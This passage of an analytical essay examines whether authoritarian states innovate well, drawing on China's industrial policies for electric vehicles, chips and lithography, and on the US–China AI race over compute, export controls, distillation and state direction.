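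Knutsen (2015), in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run*, used a different measure and reached a result more favourable to democracies. He estimated how much of each country's growth did not come from extra workers or capital, and attributed this remainder to technology. By this measure, technology improved faster in democracies, which he explained by the freer flow of ideas. Both results could be right, because a country can become more productive by adopting foreign inventions without patenting anything of its own.

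Neither measure is much use for judging a secret weapons programme. Governments do not patent their bomb designs, and a new missile adds nothing to a country's measured productivity. Patent counts also do not show how long an invention took or how much it cost.

Kornai took a simpler approach and listed 87 revolutionary innovations made during the life of the Soviet Union. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, report that 86 of them came from capitalist economies and only one from a socialist economy. But the Soviet Union launched both the first satellite and the first person into orbit, so the list must leave out at least one of the best-known Soviet achievements. It also counts Nazi Germany and other dictatorships with private firms as capitalist, so the result is better evidence against state ownership than against authoritarian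 rule.

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to soft budget constraints. They looked for the same effect among drug companies and found that firms that formed more research alliances with small independent companies also developed more new kinds of drug. Successful firms may attract more partners, so this does not prove that the alliances caused the discoveries. If the alliances did cause them, a state could get some of the same benefit by dividing its money among independent funders and letting each of them stop funding a project.

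## 2000 to 2026: China's state-directed industries

Although China is a one-party state, the Communist Party has for decades left much of its economic policy to competing provinces and cities, and has let private firms grow alongside state-owned ones. Chinese factories now build about 70 per cent of the world's electric cars, but China still relies on foreign machinery to make its most advanced chips. The same party directed both industries, so the difference must come largely from the technologies and from how officials organised the work.

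### Smart authoritarianism

The political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that autocracies can innovate. She starts from Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma", in which a ruler can keep tight control of society or allow the freedoms that growth needs, but not both. In her article for Chatham House, she argues that China's leaders found a third way, which she calls smart authoritarianism. They trained a skilled workforce, let students and scientists join research networks abroad, and used foreign investment to bring in technology. They also tolerated private companies, private media and good universities, all under party oversight. Their repression became less visible too, with censors often slowing access to a page or burying a complaint under other posts instead of blocking it. Lind tells Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, that the party learned much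 of this from Singapore, whose leader Lee Kuan Yew visited China several times to give advice.

Lind counts small improvements in production as innovation, including those of firms that "shave off a few seconds or a few dollars". By that standard, China has clearly succeeded. She accepts that political control reduces growth somewhat, and says that when Xi Jinping adopts a policy that hurts the economy, he knows it will. This may be true of some policies, but it makes the theory hard to test, because outsiders can't tell a deliberate sacrifice from a mistake by a badly informed leader.

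In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of Lind's book, Bequelin (2026) doubts that authoritarian rule explains much of China's success. He points to its huge home market, its entrepreneurs overseas, and its luck in becoming a cheap exporter just as world trade was opening up. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore modernised in similar ways under different kinds of government. *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978 to 2020* (Naughton, 2021) says that China's economy first took off without much industrial policy.

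Bequelin also argues that smart authoritarianism works only if the state can "read social conditions accurately and in real time", so that it knows where it can safely relax control. If he is right, Lind's theory can hold only if the information claim is mostly false of China.

### How officials direct an industry

Beijing usually sets a target in a five-year plan or a ministry document. Local officials, who depend on the party for promotion, then try to attract firms in the favoured industry. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* lists what they can offer, including subsidies, tax breaks, land, worker training and government orders. Many cities also buy shares in firms through their own investment funds.

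*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses 3.7 million government documents to trace the origins of 115,679 Chinese policies. Local governments had originated 82 per cent of the policies they carried out between 2004 and 2020, and about three-quarters of those spread between localities without explicit action by Beijing. For most of that time, the party tended to promote officials who came up with new policies.

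A firm that one city rejects can apply to another, so a country run this way will fund nearly all good projects but also many bad ones. If five cities decide independently, and each approves a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2, like the reviewers in the earlier example, the chance that at least one approves is 99.8 per cent for a good project and 67 per cent for a bad one.

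Competition between cities has another drawback. Luo and colleagues find that officials avoid copying a good policy from someone competing for the same promotion, because doing so would make their rival look better.

Since 2013 Beijing has taken back much of the initiative. The share of top-down policies in local portfolios has risen by 40 per cent, and the party now promotes officials for carrying out central policies rather than inventing their own. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, also identify 2013 as the turning point. Central control solves the problem of jealous rivals, but it leads cities to back industries that do not suit them. Luo and colleagues judged suitability by whether a region already had the right suppliers and private firms investing in the industry. They roughly estimate that the losses from centralisation have exceeded the gains.

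### Electric vehicles

China's science ministry began a large programme of electric-car research in 2001. Chinese firms were decades behind in petrol engines, and Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer who became science minister in 2007, argued that they could compete with foreigners on more equal terms in electric ones. The government began subsidising electric vehicles in selected cities in 2009. In 2012 it set a target of five million sales in total by 2020, although buyers took fewer than 13,000 that year. It met the target. (These figures include plug-in hybrids.)

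Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that the government had spent $231 billion on the electric vehicle industry between 2009 and 2023. About four-fifths went to buyers as rebates or exemptions from sales tax. Support per vehicle fell from about $13,900 in 2018 to $4,600 in 2023. His total leaves out cheap land and credit, so it is probably too low.

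The government paid a subsidy for each vehicle, which gave firms a reason to claim for vehicles they had not built. In 2016 the finance ministry inspected 90 manufacturers and named five that had cheated it of about 1 billion yuan ($150 million). One had claimed money for more than a thousand vehicles it had not finished building. The fraud resembled the inflated "sputnik" harvest reports of 1958, but this time Beijing sent inspectors to check the numbers.

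By 2019 about 500 companies had registered to make electric vehicles, and most of them soon disappeared. Byton, which had state-owned investors, spent more than $1 billion and never put a car on the market. The city of Hefei did better with the carmaker NIO, leading a $1 billion rescue in 2020 and later selling part of its stake at a profit. The government also let Tesla open a wholly owned factory in Shanghai in 2019. Tesla trained local suppliers, and competition from it forced Chinese carmakers to improve.

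In 2025 Chinese factories built about 16.6 million electric vehicles and exported 2.6 million. Nearly half of new vehicles sold in China that year were electric, compared with the fifth the government had hoped for.

China's carmakers can build far more cars than they can sell. AlixPartners, a consultancy, counted 129 brands selling electric vehicles in China in 2024 and expected only 15 of them to be financially viable by 2030. It estimated that car factories were running at about half their capacity. Cities keep weak carmakers open to protect jobs and tax revenue, a local form of the soft budget constraint, and carmakers have fought a price war since 2023. In July 2025 Xi asked party officials whether every province needed to develop electric vehicles. The same month Reuters reported that Neta, a struggling carmaker, had recorded at least 64,719 sales early by insuring cars before anyone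 had bought them.

Customers still gave the industry an independent check, because a city that kept a bad carmaker alive could not make people in Brazil buy its cars. The state's main contribution was to create demand years before electric cars could compete on price, and to keep paying. The US Congress, by contrast, ended the tax credit for electric cars in 2025. Democracies can sustain their support too, though. Norway has favoured electric cars since the 1990s, and almost all new cars sold there are now electric. Chinese officials were poor at choosing winners, and the large state-owned carmakers fell behind BYD, a private company that had started out making batteries.

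### The chip fund and the Wuhan factory

A chipmaker has to spend billions before it can sell anything, so customers take much longer to expose a bad one. In 2014 the government created a national chip fund, which buys shares in firms instead of giving them grants. It raised 139 billion yuan that year, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion altogether. The government wanted China to make 40 per cent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The research firm IC Insights put the actual share for 2020 at about 16 per cent, including chips from foreign-owned factories in China.

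In the summer of 2022 party investigators began investigating the fund's chief executive, Ding Wenwu, and several managers of the company that ran it. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, who had led Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that received money from the fund and defaulted on its debts in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption. Corruption did not ruin all of the fund's investments. Yangtze Memory, a Unigroup company that the fund invested in, now makes competitive memory chips.

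Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC) in Wuhan was a plainer failure. People with no experience of making chips founded it in 2017 and promised to invest 128 billion yuan. A district government put in 200 million yuan for a tenth of the company, while the majority owner put in nothing. HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. In December 2019 it held a ceremony to welcome a lithography machine from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, and a few weeks later it mortgaged the machine. In July 2020 the district published a report warning that the project had run out of money and might stall, then took the report offline. HSMC dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made a chip.

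The district's officials backed HSMC with little idea whether its founders could build a chip factory, so fear does not explain their decision. Perón had likewise been unable to judge his fusion expert. Wuhan's officials were also competing with other cities, several of which lost money on similar factories at about the same time. In October 2020 a spokeswoman for the national planning agency complained about chip companies with no experience, no technology and no talent. Beijing had learned of the problem within about three years, much sooner than Saddam learned that his magnets were not working. Unpaid contractors had helped expose it by going to court, and Chinese journalists had reported the story.

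### The lithography machines

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The narrowest line it can print is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in practice. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an NA of 0.33 the lines can be as narrow as 12 nanometres. Chipmakers can get finer patterns from DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and adds errors.

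EUV light is very hard to make and use. In ASML's machines, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Each mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light, so after ten mirrors less than 3 per cent is left. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and under American pressure the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

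In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. According to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which carries part of the Reuters report, the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The project looks like a priority programme. State media have said that Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi, is in charge of chip strategy. The technology company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across firms and institutes. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) says that former ASML engineers built the prototype under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* names one of the recruits as Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology.

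The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines first went on general sale in 2019. If the Chinese engineers succeed in 2030, they will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years, compared with ASML's 18. But like Kurchatov's team, they began with a rival's design, and they also had some of the rival's staff and parts.

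News from the autumn of 2026 does not suggest that China's EUV machines are ahead of schedule. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that in October a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no dates. The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, or 2029 to 2031. ASML's production machines use sources of hundreds of watts. A machine with a 250-watt source can expose over a hundred wafers an hour, so one with a 15-watt source would expose fewer than ten.

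Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. One expert, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that announcing a prototype helps them raise money. For outsiders, these announcements are therefore weaker evidence of progress than a working chip would be. Officials in Beijing may also have trouble telling progress from publicity.

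Foreign forecasts have also been unreliable. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expected that China would not make advanced DUV machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. A month later The Information reported that a state-backed Shanghai company was already mass-producing them for three Chinese chipmakers, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). This recalls the CIA's forecast of August 1949, but the surprise was smaller than it looks. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year and ASML's at 130. The leading Chinese DUV machine also uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells them only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

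Stanciuc quotes an analyst who says the DUV lithography work needed "a central orchestrating power" to bring thousands of suppliers and customers together. Huawei now invests in the suppliers and gets chipmakers to try their machines. Command from the top suits lithography better than it suited electric cars, because a lithography machine is useless unless its laser, optics and moving stage all work together, while car companies could work separately and let buyers choose between them. In lithography, though, a company does most of the coordinating.

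### Did subsidies make firms more productive?

An industry can grow very large while wasting money. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) tested whether Chinese subsidies made firms more efficient. They used data on direct subsidies, which listed companies have had to disclose since 2007. The disclosed total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. They measured productivity as the part of a firm's sales that its workers, assets and materials did not account for, and examined how each firm's productivity changed as its subsidies rose or fell from year to year.

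Subsidies tended to go to bigger but less productive firms, whose productivity fell slightly afterwards. Even money labelled for research had no clear effect on productivity or research spending. Firms employed more people in the year they received a subsidy and fewer the year after, perhaps because they were hiring to qualify. Managers told economists that they used brokers, who find subsidies and fill in the forms for a commission, so a manager might not know what a subsidy was for.

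Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. If officials give money to firms they expect to struggle, subsidies will look harmful even when they help. The data also cover only a small part of state support. In *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund study, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) put the full cost of that support at about 4 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $700 billion. They estimate that the support lowers productivity across the economy by 1.2 per cent by drawing labour and capital into the wrong firms.

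Other studies give a more mixed picture. Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, found that subsidies hurt firms' economic performance but encouraged innovation in high-technology industries. Two teams studied the same government fund for small technology firms and reached different results. One compared recipients with similar firms and found that recipients had more patents and exports. The other compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant and found no effect on patents or survival. The second method is more convincing because firms close to the cut-off are likely to be much alike.

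These findings do not show whether the subsidies achieved their strategic purpose. Branstetter and colleagues also summarise research on shipbuilding, where subsidies greatly increased China's output and its share of the world market but did little for profits or innovation. A government that wants shipyards in case of war might still consider those subsidies worthwhile, even though an economist would call them a waste.

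### What Beijing may not hear

Weapons that nobody uses can stay faulty for years. In July 2023 Xi replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, the military branch that operates China's nuclear missiles. Six months later Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and silos in western China with lids that did not work properly. The water claim is hard to assess because most of China's newer missiles use solid fuel. The Pentagon wrote in its 2024 report on the Chinese military that an investigation had probably led to repairs of the silos.

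If these reports are right, the Rocket Force is a good example of information filtering. Officers and contractors must have known about the lids, but Xi apparently did not, and he acted when he found out. There were too few physical tests to expose the problem. In September 2024 China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time in 44 years, but one launch could not test the lids on hundreds of silos. However, the evidence comes mostly from leaks by a rival government, and Xi may also have had political reasons for removing generals.

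The purge then spread to people Xi had chosen himself. The party expelled two former defence ministers in 2024. Xi had brought in Wang Houbin, a naval officer with no ties to the Rocket Force, to clean it up, but the party expelled him too in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. Inspections on this scale make it riskier to hide faults, but reporting them is no safer than before, because an officer who reports a faulty lid today may have to explain why he accepted it in 2021.

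The government has also been publishing less economic data. It stopped releasing the youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it reached 21.3 per cent, and resumed five months later with a new method that excluded students and gave a rate of 14.9 per cent. In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, a prominent economist, told an audience in Washington that recent growth might have been about 2 per cent a year, when the official figure was close to 5. According to The Wall Street Journal, Xi ordered an investigation and the authorities barred Gao from speaking in public. Xi may well see better figures than the public, but if well-known economists are afraid to dispute the official ones, he has fewer ways to learn when his own are wrong.

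Entrepreneurs learned a similar lesson in 2020. That October Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of his finance company, Ant, which would have been the largest listing in history. Ma did not appear in public for almost three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 and later restricted ride-hailing, video games and private tutoring. In May 2021 Wang Xing, who runs the delivery company Meituan, posted a thousand-year-old poem about an emperor who burned books. Investors took it as criticism of the government and sold Meituan's shares, and Wang deleted the post.

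Some of the new rules addressed real problems, such as the risks in Ant's lending. The evidence that entrepreneurs now censor themselves is mostly anecdotal, because people who keep quiet leave no record. In February 2025 Xi tried to reassure entrepreneurs by inviting Ma and other business leaders to a televised meeting, which may revive investment but gave them no right to criticise him.

### How Beijing finds things out

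The party has developed several ways to bypass its own officials when gathering information, and the clearest evidence that they can work comes from air pollution. Local governments used to run the monitoring stations, and Beijing judged them partly on the results. From 2013, Beijing installed automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the capital. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and after each city's monitors went live and found that reported particle pollution rose by 35 per cent. Local officials had been understating pollution, since the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier.

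Inspectors do the same for things sensors can't measure. Teams from Beijing visited every province in 2016 and 2017 to check on pollution, took complaints from residents and had about 18,000 officials disciplined. Citizens can also petition higher authorities about local abuses. But until 2013, Beijing ranked provinces by how many petitioners reached the capital, which gave local officials a reason to intercept them.

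Even China's censors allow some complaints. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of social media posts before censors could remove them, then checked which were deleted. Censors often left harsh criticism of officials alone but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets, whether or not they criticised the government. Lind describes supervised civic groups as another source of information about social problems. These channels are better at exposing corruption among local officials than mistakes by Xi.

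Local experiments may be the most useful source of information for industrial policy, because Beijing can compare results across the cities that tried a policy without having to trust any one mayor's report. But if the party promotes officials for copying central policies closely, as Luo and colleagues find it has since 2013, cities will try fewer different policies and Beijing will have less to compare.

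## 2017 to 2026: state direction and the AI race

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and turn China into the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry soon named a "national team" of companies and gave each one a field. Baidu would work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on city management, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 to work on computer vision.

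The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, too late for it to be on the list. Its cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025. Alibaba was on the list and now makes some of China's best models, but the ministry had wanted it to manage traffic. Like most people in Silicon Valley, the planners had not foreseen that large language models would become the centre of the race.

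### Who directs AI in each country

Private laboratories build the best models in both countries. Private companies have moved ahead of state efforts in Chinese computing before. Bequelin (2026) recalls in *Shooting the Suns* that a group led by an engineer from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the country's first private computer company in 1984. The company soon overtook state-led efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters, and ministries became some of its first customers.

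Beijing influences the laboratories mostly through what it pays for and what it permits. In January 2025 it set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) fund for AI companies. That August it set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027. Companies need regulators' approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the government can stop them from importing chips.

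Washington has less control over American AI laboratories, which get much of their money from investors and customers. In January 2025 President Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. That July, the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth at most $200 million each. The American government's most powerful tool is export control, which it uses against Chinese laboratories.

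Neither country therefore has a fully state-directed AI effort, in which the government sets the goals and allocates the chips, money and people, though China is closer to one.

### The American lead

Estimates of the American lead in AI range from three to nine months. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put it at about six months, and Dan Wang estimated six to nine in November. DeepSeek's researchers put it at about three to six months in October, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information.

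These figures depend on when one measures. Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory, usually releases a major model every six months, so a single release can change the gap between it and American laboratories by several months.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, uses the newspaper's preferred measure, performance, and puts the gap at only about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. That figure is compatible with an American lead of several months. When scores are close to the maximum, a small gap can hide a large difference in reliability. If an American model answers 93 per cent of a test's questions correctly and a Chinese model answers 90 per cent, the Chinese score is about 3 per cent lower, but the Chinese model makes ten mistakes for every seven the American one makes.

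Moonshot released its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. It leads the models whose weights anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and says it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but has kept its weights private. The comparisons leave out unreleased American models, such as one that OpenAI withheld in September over safety concerns, so the real gap between Chinese and American models may be wider.

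### Compute

The gap in compute is much larger. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times as much as China, and Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States hosts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI compute. China would then have about 11 per cent at Wang's ratio, or 8 per cent at Parrack's.

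China would be much further behind if it had only its own chips. Feith, who argues for tight export controls, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. The estimate for American companies, which have most of their chips made in Taiwan, is 6.89 million, or at least 43 times as many. Feith also reports that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

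Chinese laboratories have filled much of the gap with American chips, some bought legally and others smuggled. After the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, renting became the more popular option. A Chinese company could legally use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, because the export rules covered shipping chips but not remote access to them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to this loophole. According to Parekh, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad.

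In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to close the loophole. Data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also restricts the supply of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. The company expects to need 12 months or more between major models if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

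Nvidia, which had much to lose, was able to delay the US government, and press reports helped to end the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. It restricted Megaspeed only after the story became public.

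Rhodium Group also estimated how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese firms under each of two American policies. The Chinese total includes compute that the firms rent abroad.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows fast | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and sales | 12 | 5 | 17 |

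Strict controls make the largest difference if China fails to expand its chip production. Rhodium Group expects Washington to choose moderate controls, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

China's shortage of compute is weak evidence about authoritarian government, because it exists mainly because the United States and its allies control the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines and have refused to sell many of them to China. An elected Chinese government that Washington saw as a rival might face the same controls.

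### How much does distillation explain?

A laboratory distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations are using increasingly sophisticated versions of this method (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

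The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's researchers. In October they thought that the American lead, now three to six months, could grow to nine months if Chinese laboratories could no longer distil American models at all. This suggests that distillation shortens the lead by three to six months. The estimate was informal and reached the public second-hand, but the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models in an internal discussion.

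Chinese laboratories have also found their own ways to save compute. The China specialist Kyle Chan described several in testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. In the usual design, it compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" uses a quick search to pick out about 2,000 earlier tokens that look relevant, then makes the full comparison only with those. For a token that comes after 100,000 others, this cuts the number of full comparisons by 98 per cent. Another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, has adopted the design.

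We will soon have better evidence about how much distillation matters. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown by the American government and American AI companies. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively, and Chinese researchers say that some American models now give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. If Chinese models keep pace through 2027 anyway, Washington's explanation will look wrong. But if they fall behind, it will be hard to tell how much losing distillation contributed, because Chinese laboratories are also losing access to rented chips.

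### Electricity, data centres and adoption

The Chinese state has been most effective at supplying electricity. Since 2020 it has added ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. Wang counts 39 nuclear power plants under construction in China and none in the United States, and he says Chinese data centres never run short of power. Power lines and data centres use known designs, so a government that can choose sites and overrule nearby residents is well placed to build them. In the United States, by contrast, anger over data centres was an issue in the November 2026 elections.

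But China now has far more electricity than its AI industry can use. An advanced AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, counting cooling and other equipment, so the 6.89 million chips in the American estimate would need about 14 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the capacity China has added since 2020. Most of the new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce only a fraction of their maximum output, but China could still easily power that many chips if it had them. More power stations can't make up for the missing chips, though cheap electricity makes Huawei's less efficient ones more practical to run.

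Beijing may also get people to use AI sooner. Wang thinks China has better coordinated plans for using AI throughout its economy. He cites a Stanford survey in which 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share, though some may have been reluctant to criticise a government priority. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that the chip shortage and Beijing's policies have pushed Chinese developers towards goals other than building the most capable model. A country whose models were six months behind could still benefit more from AI if its factories and hospitals adopted it two years sooner.

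### Police contracts and facial recognition

The best evidence that an authoritarian state's demand can promote AI innovation comes from facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether the technology strengthens the Chinese government and whether its purchases lead firms to innovate. They combined records of 9,267 protests and other signs of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They also identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and counted the software each had registered with the industry ministry.

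Local police bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest. Protests might be more common in fast-growing cities that would have bought the technology anyway, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather data to predict unrest. Weather affects how much people protest but does not depend on a city's economic prospects. The predicted unrest had a similar effect on police purchases.

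Facial recognition also seemed to reduce unrest. Weather that normally encourages protests led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. Contracts with other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so local wealth or modernity is less likely to explain the difference. Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

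Beraja and colleagues measured innovation by following firms before and after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Two years after the contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. These included products for commercial customers, and firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer. Data from the police systems probably contributed to the gains, because a firm could use what it learned from them in other products. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

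The results show that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, at least in this industry. But a count of new software is a poor measure of originality, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of the software as small inventions. They do not claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI. Police contracts are also unlikely to have helped language-model developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek as much as they helped facial-recognition firms. Police cameras produce the data that facial recognition needs, but training a language model takes text, computer code and a great deal of compute.

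### Orders to use Chinese chips

Beijing has made the chip shortage worse in the short run by restricting foreign chips itself. In September 2025 regulators told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only domestic chips, and that some unfinished ones had to remove foreign chips already installed. Beijing was still blocking Nvidia imports in November 2026, when Nvidia announced it was ending all sales to China.

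Such pressure can slow AI development, as it reportedly did at DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. These problems, along with slow data preparation, delayed the model beyond its planned May launch.

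Training is harder than running a finished model because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and constantly exchange results. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips and each fails on average once in five years. A chip will then fail about every four and a half hours, and engineers can restart from a saved copy. If each chip fails once a year instead, interruptions come every 53 minutes. Slow connections between chips and immature software cause further delays. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips at once, so a fault affects fewer people.

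Nobody seems to have hidden this problem out of fear. DeepSeek, Huawei and probably the officials knew that the training had failed, and DeepSeek could change its plans. The government accepted worse chips in the short term in the hope of better Chinese ones later, since Huawei can improve its chips and software only if demanding customers use them. The American restrictions of November 2026 make this policy look more sensible than it did a year earlier, because companies that had prepared to use Huawei chips stand to lose less.

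The policy will succeed only if Huawei catches up. Wang thinks Chinese chips are at least a decade from being competitive. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Huawei to remain behind through the end of the decade even if it meets all its targets. Huawei hopes to make up for its older production methods by stacking layers of circuits. Its first AI chip to use this technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship stacked chips made with a more advanced process.

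### Idle data centres

China had too many data centres while it was short of compute. Local governments rushed to build AI data centres after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that officials and companies had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. It cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many centres were running at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity and that the government was considering a national network to sell the surplus.

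Much of this capacity was unsuitable for the work companies wanted to do. Some developers had no experience of AI. They put data centres in remote provinces with cheap power, far from customers who needed quick answers, or filled them with mixtures of chips that could not easily train a large model together. Officials could report how many chips were installed long before anyone asked whether the chips were useful, much as officials in 1958 reported tonnes of steel that industry could not use.

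Beijing found out within about two years. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The reports of idle centres come mostly from 2025, and demand for compute has grown greatly since, so some of the centres have probably found customers. The severe shortage that Wang describes in November 2026 is of the best chips, and the idle centres could do little to relieve it.

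### Limits on firms and researchers

Chinese laboratories also have to worry about their own government. Wang argues that the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's AI team can never forget what happened to Jack Ma. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

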